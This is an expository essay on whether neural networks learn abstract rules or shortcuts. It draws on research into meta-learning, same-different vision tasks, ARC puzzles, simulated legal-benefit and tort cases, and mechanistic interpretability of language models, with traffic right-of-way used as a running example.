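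Lake and Baroni gave people and the network the same test in an invented language. The 14 examples showed, for instance, that "dax" means a red circle and "lug" a blue one, that "dax fep" means three red circles, and that "dax kiki lug" means blue, then red. People gave exactly the right sequence for new instructions 80.7% of the time, and the network did so 82.4% of the time. The scores were close partly because Lake and Baroni had trained the network to make typical human mistakes about as often as people do.

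For SCAN, Lake and Baroni shuffled the meanings of words between episodes so that the network could not tie a word permanently to one action. Its error rate on the "jump" commands was 0.22%, compared with 99.27% for the same type of network after ordinary training, but it got every one of the longer commands wrong. They conclude that meta-learning works when a new task resembles those the network has practised, even if the test items are new, but that it does not by itself carry over to kinds of task the network has not practised. A network trained on thousands of invented priority codes might therefore well learn a real one from a few examples, but it could still fail at a crossing with more cars than it had practised with.

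### Same or different

Two objects can be the same whatever they look like, so a network cannot detect sameness by recognising either of them. This makes "same" about the simplest abstract rule to test with pictures. Convolutional networks had surprising trouble with it, although they were already excellent at recognising objects.

Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018), in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, trained a network on two tasks using the same pictures. Each picture showed small black-and-white square patterns on a blank background. One task was to classify the patterns as side by side or one above the other, and the other was to detect whether any two were identical. Each training run used 20 million images. The network always learned the arrangement task quickly and reached nearly 100% accuracy. When the pictures were more than 60 pixels across, more than half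 of the runs on the sameness task never rose above chance.

Making the patterns larger did not make the sameness task harder, even though larger patterns can differ in many more ways. This suggests that the network was not memorising individual patterns. Ricci and his colleagues think it built filters that subtract one region of the picture from another, with a separate filter for each relative position of the two patterns. The network would then need many more filters for a larger picture, because the patterns can be arranged in more ways, whereas a rule about sameness would work at any distance. In an older set of picture puzzles, people learned the puzzle that was hardest for the networks from about six examples, but the best network was still near chance after a million.

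This result is less discouraging for right of way than it looks, because "to the right of" is a spatial relation and the networks learned spatial relations easily. But they only had to judge positions within the picture, not from each driver's point of view.

Puebla and Bowers tested larger convolutional networks on the same-different relation in 2022. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) reports that these networks did well on pictures similar to those in training, but that their accuracy fell sharply when the relation appeared in a different kind of picture. It also found that convolutional networks can learn the relation through meta-learning, so the architecture alone does not explain the earlier drop in accuracy.

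Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, started with networks already trained on large collections of ordinary images. They made four sets of pictures, with two objects in each picture: squiggles (closed curves in black outline), handwritten characters, coloured and textured shapes, or photographs of things. They trained a network further on one set and tested it on all four, always with objects it had not seen. Networks without the earlier training stayed at chance on squiggles even after training on them.

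The best results came from a vision transformer, which takes patches of an image as input, that was first trained with CLIP's method. Each row of the table shows the dataset used for further training, and each column shows the percentage of correct answers on one test set. Guessing would give 50%.

| Trained further on | Squiggles | Characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
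| Squiggles | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 |
| Characters | 55.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 91.2 |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0 | 55.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Photographs | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 |

The network trained on squiggles could also judge photographs, but the one trained on photographs was perfect on new photographs and useless on squiggles. This is probably because two different photographs usually differ in colour and texture as well as shape, so a network can tell them apart by comparing colours. That shortcut doesn't work on squiggles, which differ only in shape. A test that used only photographs would not have distinguished the two networks.

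These figures are medians over five training runs, and one of the runs on squiggles generalised much worse. "Same" also meant identical down to the pixel in these pictures. But the networks trained on squiggles were up to 90% right on realistic images of three-dimensional objects, which they had never trained on, so it is unlikely that they were only comparing pixels. CLIP itself had done badly on relations, but Tartaglini and colleagues show that a similar network can improve a lot with a modest amount of well-chosen training.

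Newer models can still favour surface features, though less so as they improve. In *Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026), vision-language models could match pictures either by their objects or by the relation between the objects. Larger and more capable models chose the relation more often. Models in general also chose it more often when a scene contained more objects or when the objects had no visual noise. The researchers compare this to child development, in which children also come to favour relations over objects.

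### Puzzles with unstated rules

In all these experiments, researchers train a network on one rule and then test it on the same rule. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, instead uses a new rule for every puzzle. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each showing a pattern before and after a transformation, and must work out the transformation and apply it to a new grid.

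For five years most programs scored below 20%, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Then a preview version of OpenAI's o3 model reached 76% on a low-effort setting and 88% on a high-effort one. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. The winner of that year's competition, which limited entrants' computing resources, scored 24%.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal by acting, without any explanation. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the organisation behind the tests, this requires exploration, planning and memory in addition to the reasoning that the earlier versions required. The scoring, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), compares the number of actions a player takes on each level with a human baseline, so a system that finds the solution only after thousands of random moves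 gets a very low score.

The results of o3 on the original ARC puzzles show that systems built on neural networks can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. A score doesn't show whether they worked out the rule the designer had in mind.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked models to state the rule as well as produce the grid. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier puzzles about 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports that people scored 91% on this set and GPT-4 scored 25%. Two years later, o3 scored about 76%, compared with 73% for people's first attempts.

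Beger and colleagues sorted the rules that the models stated into three groups by hand: the intended rule, an unintended rule that still fits all the examples, and a rule that doesn't fit them. The models received the grids as text, with a digit for each colour, and the digits were meant to be arbitrary. In one puzzle the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, then by colour digit, and removing the first two. This rule fitted every example but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, where the answer was the colour in the middle, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the second smallest of the rarest digits and happened to be right.

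About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's, although roughly another 19% of the human rules were missing or too unclear to classify. The comparison is not quite fair to the models, since people saw pictures and had no digits to mislead them. Beger and colleagues accept that people might take similar shortcuts with text. Their objection to inferring an understanding of the concept from a high score holds either way.

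When the models received images instead, their accuracy understated how often they found the intended rule. Even with software tools, o3 produced only 29.2% of the grids correctly, but it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles. Gemini got 5.8% of the grids right and stated the intended rule for 23.5%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid. A model can therefore find a rule but fail to apply it correctly. A model may not use the rule it states, but the grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases that the team examined. All three models are now old, and newer ones may take fewer shortcuts.

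One can also check whether a model has learned the intended rule by testing it on more grids per puzzle. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generated 1,600 new puzzles about the same concepts, each with three examples and ten test grids. They tested models with public weights, not the strongest commercial ones. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

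If the model had either the full rule for each puzzle or none of it, it would have solved all ten grids in about 63.5% of the puzzles. If it had an independent 63.5% chance of solving each grid, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of the puzzles (0.635¹⁰ ≈ 0.01). The actual figure lies between the two. The model probably had the full rule for some puzzles and, for many others, a partial rule or a shortcut that worked on only some grids. Copying errors in large grids may explain part of the shortfall from 63.5%, because a single wrong cell counted as a failure.

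The number of examples also mattered, because more examples exclude more of the wrong rules. A small network that Mondorf and colleagues trained from scratch solved all ten grids in 2% of the puzzles with three examples per puzzle and in 58.3% with 24, the latter well above the score of every language model in the study. The language models were weakest on counting, putting things in order and "same or different". Qwen3.5-27B got only 36.3% of the "same or different" grids right, so it still had difficulty with the relation that convolutional networks failed at in 2018 when that relation was one part of a larger puzzle.

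### What a puzzle leaves out

All of these are decoupling tests, and the later networks passed versions that the earlier ones failed. But the rules are simpler than right-before-left because they have no exceptions. "Jump twice" means JUMP JUMP in every SCAN command, whereas a police officer can override right-before-left. A network can therefore master SCAN without learning when to set a rule aside.

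Nobody can break the rule of a grid puzzle, either. An example that does not fit a proposed rule shows that the proposal is wrong, while a recorded driver who fails to yield to the right has broken a rule that still applies. The closest these experiments come to rule-breaking is the human mistakes that Lake and Baroni mixed into their training data. When the network chose its answers at random according to its own probabilities, it made such mistakes at roughly the human rate. When they took its most probable answer each time, the best training run got every test instruction right, but only because most of the training answers were correct, as in the stop-sign calculation.

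Exceptions are easier to add to an experiment than norms are. Researchers in artificial intelligence and law have included exceptions in experiments with invented cases about welfare benefits and tort, the law of liability for harm.

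## Experiments with simulated legal cases

In *Neural Networks and Open Texture* (1993), the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon tested whether a neural network could learn a legal rule from decided cases alone. He wrote the rule for a fictional welfare benefit, then used a program to generate applicants and decide their claims by that rule. Because he knew the rule, he could check what a network had learned against it.

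The benefit helps pensioners with the cost of visiting a spouse in hospital. An applicant must meet all six conditions:

1. She is at least 60, or he is at least 65.
2. The applicant paid contributions in at least four of the last five relevant years.
3. The applicant is the patient's spouse.
4. The applicant is not absent from the UK.
5. The applicant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The applicant lives within 50 miles of the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, and further away if the patient is an out-patient.

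Marriage and absence are yes-or-no facts. Capital has a threshold, and the contributions need counting. Age and distance are harder because their effect depends on other facts. Sex matters only between 60 and 64, and living 74 miles away qualifies the spouse of an out-patient but disqualifies the spouse of an in-patient. Neither the distance nor the patient's status predicts the outcome at all on its own.

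Bench-Capon thought this kind of dependence distinguished law from tasks that networks already did well, such as recognising letters or speech, where the inputs are all of one type and contribute in much the same way. This overstates the difference, since the significance of a dark pixel also depends on the pixels around it, but it was a good reason to test networks on conditions of this kind.

Bench-Capon trained networks with one, two and three intermediate layers on 2,400 cases, half of them eligible. Each network had 64 inputs, 12 for the relevant facts and 52 for irrelevant numbers. On 2,000 new cases, the networks decided 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% correctly, respectively.

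For a rationale test of the age condition, he then made up applicants who met every other condition, only some of whom met the one about age. The networks with one and two intermediate layers approved applicants of almost any age, including small children. The network with three took some account of age, but its thresholds were far too low and differed by 15 years between men and women instead of five. A similar test showed that all three networks ignored the distance condition.

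### How to score 99% with four conditions

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software, averaging over 50 runs. They distinguish two ways of generating the refused applicants. For a type A refusal, the program picks one condition, makes the applicant fail it, and draws all the other facts at random. The applicant usually fails several other conditions too, and in the original data refused applicants failed an average of 4.1 of the six conditions. For a type B refusal, the applicant fails one condition and meets the other five.

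*Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, by Steging, Renooij and Verheij, describes one generated applicant, a woman of 84. She has paid four of her five contributions, is in the UK, and has £1,569. Her spouse, the patient, is an out-patient 74 miles away, so she qualifies.

A rationale test on age changes only the woman's age, from 84 to 30. She no longer qualifies, and a network that ignores age gets the case wrong. A rationale test on distance keeps her age at 84 but moves her to a house 20 miles from the hospital. She then fails to qualify because her spouse is an out-patient. If the hospital admits her spouse as an in-patient, she qualifies again.

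In an ordinary type A test, the program would also set her age to 30, but it would generate all her other details at random. She would have a 6 in 32 chance of having paid enough contributions, a 1 in 2 chance of being the spouse, a 1 in 2 chance of being in the UK and about a 3 in 10 chance of having little enough capital. Her chance of meeting all four conditions would be about 1.4%. In the other 98.6% of such cases, a network that has learned nothing about age would still be correct to refuse her, because she fails at least one of these conditions.

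Bench-Capon had explained his results with a rougher version of this calculation. In it, a network tests four of the six conditions and treats the other two as always met. Of the 1,200 applicants who should be refused, 800 are certain to fail at least one of the four. If each condition fails half the time, 15 in 16 of the remaining 400, or 375, also fail at least one. The network also approves all 1,200 eligible applicants, so it decides 2,375 of 2,400 cases correctly. Bench-Capon gives this as 98.95%, very close to what his networks scored. With the ranges that Steging and colleagues used for age, capital and the other variables, the figure rises to about 99.8%.

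### More cases or better cases

The table gives average percentage scores from *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* for networks with one intermediate layer. The last two columns give the results of the rationale tests.

| Training cases | Type A test | Type B test | Age and sex | Distance and patient's status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 type A | 99.0 | 72.4 | 52.1 | 50.1 |
| 2,400 type B | 96.1 | 90.5 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
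| 50,000 type A | 99.8 | 81.0 | 60.2 | 64.4 |
| 50,000 type B | 99.6 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.2 |

The scores in the top row are poor. A network that approves everyone would score 50% on the distance test, so these networks had learned nothing about distance. On the age test, approving everyone would score 42.5%, and refusing only children aged ten and under would score about 52%.

Training on 50,000 type A cases instead of 2,400 helped surprisingly little. With one, two or three intermediate layers, the networks scored between 60% and 67% on the two rationale tests. On the type B test they scored 81% to 83%. A network that applied exactly four of the six conditions would score 83.3% on that test, because it would wrongly approve everyone who failed only one of the other two.

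The likely reason is that few of the extra cases were informative. The four easier conditions explain all but about six of the refusals in 2,400 type A cases, and all but about 120 in 50,000. A set of 2,400 type B cases contains 400 refusals that those conditions cannot explain, and networks trained on it did much better on the rationale tests than networks trained on 50,000 type A cases. Networks trained on 50,000 type B cases scored between 96% and 99% and placed the age thresholds correctly, at 60 for women and 65 for men.

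With only 2,400 cases, training on type B lowered the score on the ordinary test from 99.0% to 96.1%. A developer who compared the two networks only on type A cases would therefore have chosen the higher-scoring network, even though it would approve a pensioner's benefit for a teenager. Bench-Capon had already warned that the best-performing network might not have the soundest rationale.

Steging and colleagues also tried a version with only the age and distance conditions and no irrelevant inputs. All the networks scored above 97% on every test, whichever type of case they had trained on. Small networks can therefore represent these conditions, so the earlier difficulty had another cause. With two conditions, half of the applicants who are too young meet the distance condition, so even type A data contain plenty of cases in which age alone determines the outcome. Removing the irrelevant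 inputs may also have helped, although Bench-Capon had found that they made little difference.

### Exceptions in tort law

Unlike the benefit, the law on liability for harm has exceptions. Steging and colleagues used two articles of the Dutch civil code, whose text appears in *Arguments, rules and cases in law* (Steging, Renooij and colleagues, 2023). A person must repair damage they caused by an unlawful act that can be imputed to them. Breaking a statutory duty is unlawful unless there is a ground of justification. Even if the act is unlawful, the person has no duty to repair the damage if the statute was not meant to protect against that kind of damage.

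Suppose a driver breaks a priority rule and hits another car. The driver has broken a statutory duty, so the act is unlawful, but a justification would cancel that conclusion. In a simplified logical form, the two main conditions are these:

Unlawful ↔ BreaksUnwrittenRule ∨ (BreaksStatute ∧ ¬Justified) ∨ (ViolatesRight ∧ ¬Justified)

Imputable ↔ Fault ∨ AnswerableByLaw ∨ AnswerableByCommonOpinion

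Here ∨ means "or". The statute shows that the paper's formulas swap the names "unlawfulness" and "imputability", but the make-up of its test sets matches the names used here.

Ten yes-or-no facts describe each case, so there are 1,024 possible cases, and in 112 of them there is a duty to repair the damage. After training on all of them, networks with one or two intermediate layers decided every case correctly, including the exceptions, and the network with three was almost perfect. But Steging and colleagues point out that a lookup table would also give the right answer in every case.

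In a harder version, the networks trained on 500 cases, which covered about 35% of the distinct ones. They still scored 98% to 99% on ordinary tests. On the rationale test for imputability, they scored between 91% and 94%. However, 112 of the 128 test cases are imputable, so a network that labeled every case imputable would score 87.5%.

It is less clear how often the networks decided the other 16 cases wrongly. The correct output for these cases is 0, but Steging and colleagues report an average output of 0.875 from the network with three intermediate layers, and conclude that it decided 87.5% of them wrongly. This does not fit their accuracy figures. A network that was wrong on 14 of the 16 cases could score at most 114 out of 128, or 89.1%, which is lower than the average accuracy of any of their networks. If all the errors fell on these 16 cases, the average error rate on them was between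 about 45% and 70%, depending on the number of layers. The reported 0.875 is exactly 14/16, and the matching figure for unlawfulness, 0.018, is about 1/56, or one of the 56 lawful cases in that test, so both figures may come from a single run.

The networks had learned imputability badly, even at 45%, although it is the simpler of the two conditions. They did better on unlawfulness, which includes an exception. If all their errors on unlawfulness were in the 56 lawful cases, they got between 13% and 22% of those cases wrong. Half of the 56 depend on the justification, so the networks must have handled it correctly at least some of the time.

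The number of informative examples again explains the difference fairly well. About 250 of the 500 training cases carried no duty to repair. On average, only about four of these would have failed on imputability alone, compared with about 15 on unlawfulness alone. A condition's complexity seems to have mattered less than how often it decided a case. Rare exceptions in traffic law are therefore likely to be hard to learn. "Unless a police officer waves you through" is easy to state, but a network that learns from recordings of ordinary driving will see few crossings where this exception changes the outcome.

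### Real and messy data

It is hard to know whether real data look more like type A or type B. Bench-Capon suggested that people mostly claim a benefit when they have some chance of getting it, so real claims that are refused would tend to fail on one or two conditions and by small margins. In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging and colleagues call type A more realistic because the experimenter controls less of it. Bench-Capon's argument seems better for benefit claims, but he admits that it depends on claimants knowing the rules. Drivers don't have to apply to use a crossing, so traffic recordings lack this self-selection and include many drivers who stop for several reasons at once.

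Court decisions may also contradict one another. In *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij generated cases about the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Legal experts had helped to set out the article's structure, in which 32 yes-or-no facts determine five issues and a violation requires all five. The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, scaled so that 0 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect. After training on 5,000 cases, the networks scored 99.5 overall, but only 93.1 and 94.9 on the rationale tests for the two most complex issues. When each non-violation in training failed on exactly one issue, these two scores rose to 98.3 and 99.1, and the overall score also rose slightly.

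Training on single failures helped most when there were few cases, as is usual in law. Steging and colleagues then flipped some of the facts at random and left the verdicts unchanged, to imitate inconsistent decisions. More flips lowered scores on both the ordinary tests and the rationale tests, but training on single failures kept its advantage on the ordinary tests until about 30% of the facts were wrong.

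Random errors are a relatively mild problem, however, because a network can average them out if it has enough cases. It can't average out a shared habit, such as that of the cyclists who wait even though they have priority.

*Arguments, rules and cases in law* reports that other learning methods also struggled with the invented benefit. A program that searched for associations between facts had trouble with distance, and one called HeRo, which produced explicit defeasible rules, left out the contributions condition. Neither was a neural network, which suggests that much of the problem comes from the data. One attraction of HeRo's rules was that they awarded the benefit by default and listed reasons for refusing it, much as drivers treat exceptions to priority rules.

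### What the simulations assume

These experiments are good evidence that a network can score highly without learning every condition, but much weaker evidence about what networks can learn in general. The network with one intermediate layer has fewer than 800 adjustable numbers. It receives age as one of 64 numbers, with no background information about the world, such as the fact that children do not draw pensions. A language model has been trained on many texts that mention pensions, and would probably use that information in the task.

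Prior knowledge doesn't guarantee sound reasoning about exceptions. In *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025) tested language models on puzzles in which witnesses call each other liars. Most of the 2024 models tested were unreliable, although o1-preview solved all the simple chains it received.

The inputs are also unrealistically clean. The network receives a 1 for a fact that someone has already established, such as that the applicant is the spouse or that a driver was at fault. Steging and colleagues generated their human rights cases partly because extracting such facts from real judgments requires legal experts. A car would have to detect from camera images that another vehicle is approaching from the right. The benefit rule also concerns only one person at a time, so the network never has to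 determine who fills which role, as it would with cars A and B at the crossing.

The experiments also don't test open texture, despite the title of Bench-Capon's paper. He says his problem only appears open-textured to someone who doesn't know the conditions. He got broadly the same results in versions with blurred boundaries, but a program had supplied the answers to those too. *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP* (Santosh, Ashley and colleagues, 2024) describes how each side in a real dispute constructs an interpretation of the law that favours its own conclusion and tries to persuade the court. A network trained on the benefit has learned nothing that would help it decide whether an army truck may stand in a park as a memorial.

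Every label in the simulated data is the decision that the rule requires, which is an advantage over recordings of driving. The networks still failed to learn some of the rule's conditions.

The remedy requires knowing the rule, since nobody can generate type B refusals or write a rationale test for distance without knowing that distance matters and how. Bench-Capon saw this as a serious drawback, as the attraction of neural networks was that they would spare people the work of analysing the law. The objection is weaker for a published rule such as right-before-left, because a tester can read section 8 and stage a crossing for each condition. But a developer who can do that can also consider programming the rule into the car directly.

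*Arguments, rules and cases in law* describes a method that requires less work from the expert, who corrects individual mistakes instead of setting out all the rules. When a rule-learning program made mistakes on the benefit cases, an expert explained why particular cases should have failed. After six explanations, the program's rules were very accurate, apart from a slightly wrong distance threshold.

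### Knowing which facts matter

Bench-Capon trained a network in reverse, from the decision to the facts, to measure which inputs influence the network. Such a measure could help find a missing condition without knowledge of the rule. Marriage and absence stood out clearly, but two of the irrelevant numbers ranked above sex. Distance and the patient's status hardly registered, because the method measures one input at a time and these two facts matter only in combination.

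In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging and colleagues repeated the attempt with SHAP and LIME, two modern tools that estimate how much each input contributed to a particular decision. For a network trained on 2,400 type A cases, SHAP exposed the problem by showing that distance had no more influence than the irrelevant numbers, and that sex and the patient's status were not among the 20 most influential inputs. For a network trained on 50,000 type A cases, distance and the patient's status both had a strong influence, as they should. Yet that network scored only 64% on the rationale test for the two together.

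With the larger training set, the network learned to use the right facts but still combined them wrongly. A list of influential inputs cannot show this error, because it leaves out what happens between the inputs and the answer. To see how a network combines facts, researchers have to examine its internal activity.

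## What has been found inside trained networks

A network's internal activity is a set of numbers in a computer's memory, which are easy to record but hard to interpret. One common tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read some fact, such as which car is on the right, from the activity of one layer. A successful probe shows that the layer contains the information, as the camera image also does, but not that the network uses it.

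A causal intervention is a better test. Researchers replace the activity that seems to track one role with the activity for another, then check whether the answer changes to the one the rule gives for the new role. A change alone is not enough, because random damage to a network also changes its answers. The clearest results so far concern the ABA and ABB patterns from the infant experiments, with words in place of syllables.

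### Roles in a large language model

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied Llama3-70B, a language model that anyone can download and inspect. Each problem consisted of two complete examples and an unfinished one, all made from randomly chosen words, along these lines:

lamp coin lamp

river tooth river

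glove star …

The pattern is ABA, so the answer is "glove". The model got 95% of such problems right, although "glove" is not a likely word after "glove star" in ordinary text.

For the intervention, the researchers needed a second problem in which the same words fill different roles:

coin lamp lamp

tooth river river

star glove …

This pattern is ABB, and the answer is again "glove". The two complete examples end in the same words as before, "lamp" and "river", but those words now fill role B instead of role A. Yang and colleagues ran the model on both problems and copied the activity at those words from the second run into the first. If the copied activity represented only the words, the answer should stay "glove". If it represented role B, the model should treat the first problem as ABB and answer "star", which is wrong in both original problems.

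They scored each intervention by how far it moved the model from "glove" towards "star":

s = [f*(star) − f*(glove)] − [f(star) − f(glove)]

Here f is the model's output score for a word before the intervention, and f* is the score afterward. If "glove" starts at 10 and "star" at 4, and the intervention lowers "glove" to 6 and raises "star" to 9, then s = 3 − (−6) = 9.

Yang and colleagues applied the test to the model's attention heads, the components of a transformer that compare each position in the text with earlier ones and copy information from those that match. The important heads formed three groups, which work in sequence:

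1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads turn words into roles. At the second "lamp" in "lamp coin lamp", such a head matches the first "lamp" and passes on its place in the example rather than the word itself. A match with the first place means role A, and a match with the second place means role B.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads continue the pattern over roles. At the end of the unfinished example, they take in the roles of the last items in the complete examples, here A and A, and predict A.
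3. In late layers, retrieval heads turn the predicted role back into a word. They match role A with the first word of the unfinished example and copy "glove" to the output.

To find the retrieval heads, the researchers kept the pattern the same and swapped only "glove" and "star" in the unfinished example. They also switched off the highest-scoring heads of each type, and the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they started with low-scoring heads in the same layers instead, they had to switch off almost every head in the model to get the same effect.

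This is good evidence of variable binding that no designer built in. Yang and colleagues think it counts against the view that networks need innate mechanisms for handling symbols, but that it also supports Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that abstract thought needs symbols of some kind. The roles were not perfectly abstract, because the output of the first two types of head still carried traces of the particular words. This may be one reason why language models reason better about some subjects than others.

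It is also unclear whether the same heads would handle the same rule in another format. The symbolic induction heads are largely the same heads that produce "function vectors", patterns of activity that represent a task the model has picked up from examples. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) cites work in which interventions on function vectors changed a model's behaviour even though the vectors varied with the format of the input. Heads that play a role when the model processes lists of words may therefore not play that role when it reads a paragraph about a crossing.

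There is some evidence that trained networks represent the roles of words in ordinary sentences. McCoy and colleagues, whose tensor-product approximations could stand in for networks' own representations, moved "clever" from the subject to the object in the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", and the network then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". Their approximation also worked for sentences with "scientist" as the subject, although they had fitted it only to sentences where "scientist" had other roles. This is the kind of systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn said networks could not guarantee.

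### What makes roles emerge

Llama's training data are too large and varied to show why it developed roles, so in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on the patterns ABA and ABB. Most were transformers with the same design as GPT-2. Each problem had one complete example followed by the first two words of another, such as "lamp coin lamp glove star", and the network had to supply the next word.

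Their main measure is the flip rate. At the third word, where the example first reveals its pattern, they averaged the network's activity over 1,000 ABA problems and again over 1,000 ABB problems made from the same words. Call these averages e_A and e_B. The words contribute equally to both, so the difference between the averages reflects the role. On a new ABA problem, they changed the activity z at the third word in every layer:

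z ← z − e_A + e_B

For an ABB problem they did the reverse. The flip rate is the percentage of problems for which the network then gives exactly the answer the other rule would give.

For each experiment, the table compares the least varied training data with data varied enough to bring the flip rate to 100% or close to it.

| What Li and Webb varied | Flip rate with little variety | Flip rate with more variety |
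|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | near 0% (200 examples) | 100% (100,000 examples) |
| Share of words tied to one role | near 0% (all words) | 98% (no words) |
| Size of vocabulary | 0% (50 words) | close to 100% (500 words) |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 5% (2 rules) | 95% (10 rules) |

The first row is the least surprising, because networks with very few training examples also failed on new problems. The second row, where every word was tied to a role, is more important. Half the words appeared only as A in training and the other half only as B, so the third word alone was enough to identify the pattern, and a network did not need to compare it with the others. Accuracy on ordinary test problems stayed near its maximum, so only the intervention or a changed test could reveal the difference.

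Li and Webb also ran the changed test, in which words that had always been A became B and vice versa. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 failed it if all their words had been tied to roles. Networks with larger vocabularies passed, even though they could have used the same shortcut. This may be because learning thousands of separate associations between words and roles is harder than learning to compare words.

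The effect of the number of rules is less certain, because the networks with ten rules also had longer patterns to learn. Their rules were patterns of five words, such as ABCBA, while the two rules were ABA and ABB.

The low figures for small vocabularies also depend on timing, because Li and Webb measured them when accuracy first reached 95%, and the flip rate rose sharply with further training. With a 50-word vocabulary, a standard network needed about 6.5 times as many steps to develop roles as to become accurate. A much smaller network, with less than 1% as many weights, took longer to become accurate, but its flip rate was already 96% at that point. Li and Webb suggest that it was too small to learn the statistical solution that the larger network found first.

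These networks had symbol abstraction heads like Llama's, but they applied the rule differently. Each network kept the two words of the unfinished example in separate parts of its activity, one for role A and one for role B. Later layers could read an answer from only one of these parts. For one rule the right word was already in that part, and for the other the middle layers rotated the activity to bring it there. Results from probes that Li and Webb trained on one rule and tested on the other fit this account. In layers 0 to 4 the probes tracked a word's role perfectly, and from layer 7 onwards they tracked whether the word was the right answer.

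The small networks had none of the symbolic induction and retrieval heads found in Llama, so two networks can follow the same rule by different internal steps. Someone who looked only for those heads would wrongly conclude that the small networks had not learned the rule.

Attention was also unnecessary. Li and Webb trained plain multilayer perceptrons, which pass all the words through successive layers of units without attention heads. All five runs reached a flip rate of 100%, although training took about twice as long as it did for the transformer. Marcus had used simpler networks of this type in his copying argument, with a separate input unit for each digit. Li and Webb's networks instead used the same vector for a word wherever it appeared. With 10,000 words, their networks could also handle words in roles those words had never filled in training. It is still unknown how a multilayer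 perceptron carries out the rule internally.

Another task was closer to the crossing because the network had to track which description belonged to whom. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", it had to answer "tall". Li and Webb changed the activity that marked a pair as first or second. With varied data, the network then always gave the other person's description. It did so 44% of the time when each word appeared only as a name or only as a description, and 23% of the time with a vocabulary of five.

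### Exact methods and partial ones

The late rise in the flip rate resembles grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but starts solving new cases much later, often suddenly. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small trained transformer performs addition modulo 113, where sums wrap round like the hours on a clock. The network represented numbers as angles and combined them with trigonometric identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on this work, the parts that carry out the general method form before test results improve, but memorised answers interfere and hide them. Test results improve suddenly as the network loses those answers.

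This network was tiny and had a single task. Larger models that learn arithmetic while training on general text seem to use a less tidy method. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the units in Llama3-8B that produce the answers to arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68. They found many units that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and slightly raise the scores of the answers that fit it. One unit, for example, responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. They call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

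A few such patterns can determine an answer. Suppose one unit boosts results from 150 to 180, another boosts even results, and a third boosts results that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Only 158, 168 and 178 get all three boosts. If a fourth unit boosts results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, only 158, the right answer, gets all four. In the real model each unit adds only a little to the scores, so an unreliable one can make a wrong answer score highest.

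Nikankin and colleagues could account for most of the model's performance with only about 200 units per layer, or 1.5%, and matched 91% of these units to a recognisable pattern. When they switched off the units for one pattern, accuracy on the sums that fitted that pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%. Sums the model got wrong had more relevant units on average than sums it got right, but together these units gave the right answer slightly less support.

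A network that drove by such heuristics might have one unit that responds to a vehicle in the right half of the image, another to a narrow side road and another to a car braking ahead, each of which could push the network towards yielding or going. It might do well in ordinary traffic but fail when several cues pointed the wrong way, as they would for a car emerging from a run-down street on the right.

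Later work makes the heuristics look less superficial. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and computer code. The same units were important in all three formats. When a model solved a calculation in one format but failed in another, copying these units' activity from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activity of the same number of random units corrected almost none. However, the important units are in the later layers, where the answer forms, so copying may have transferred a finished answer rather than repaired the calculation.

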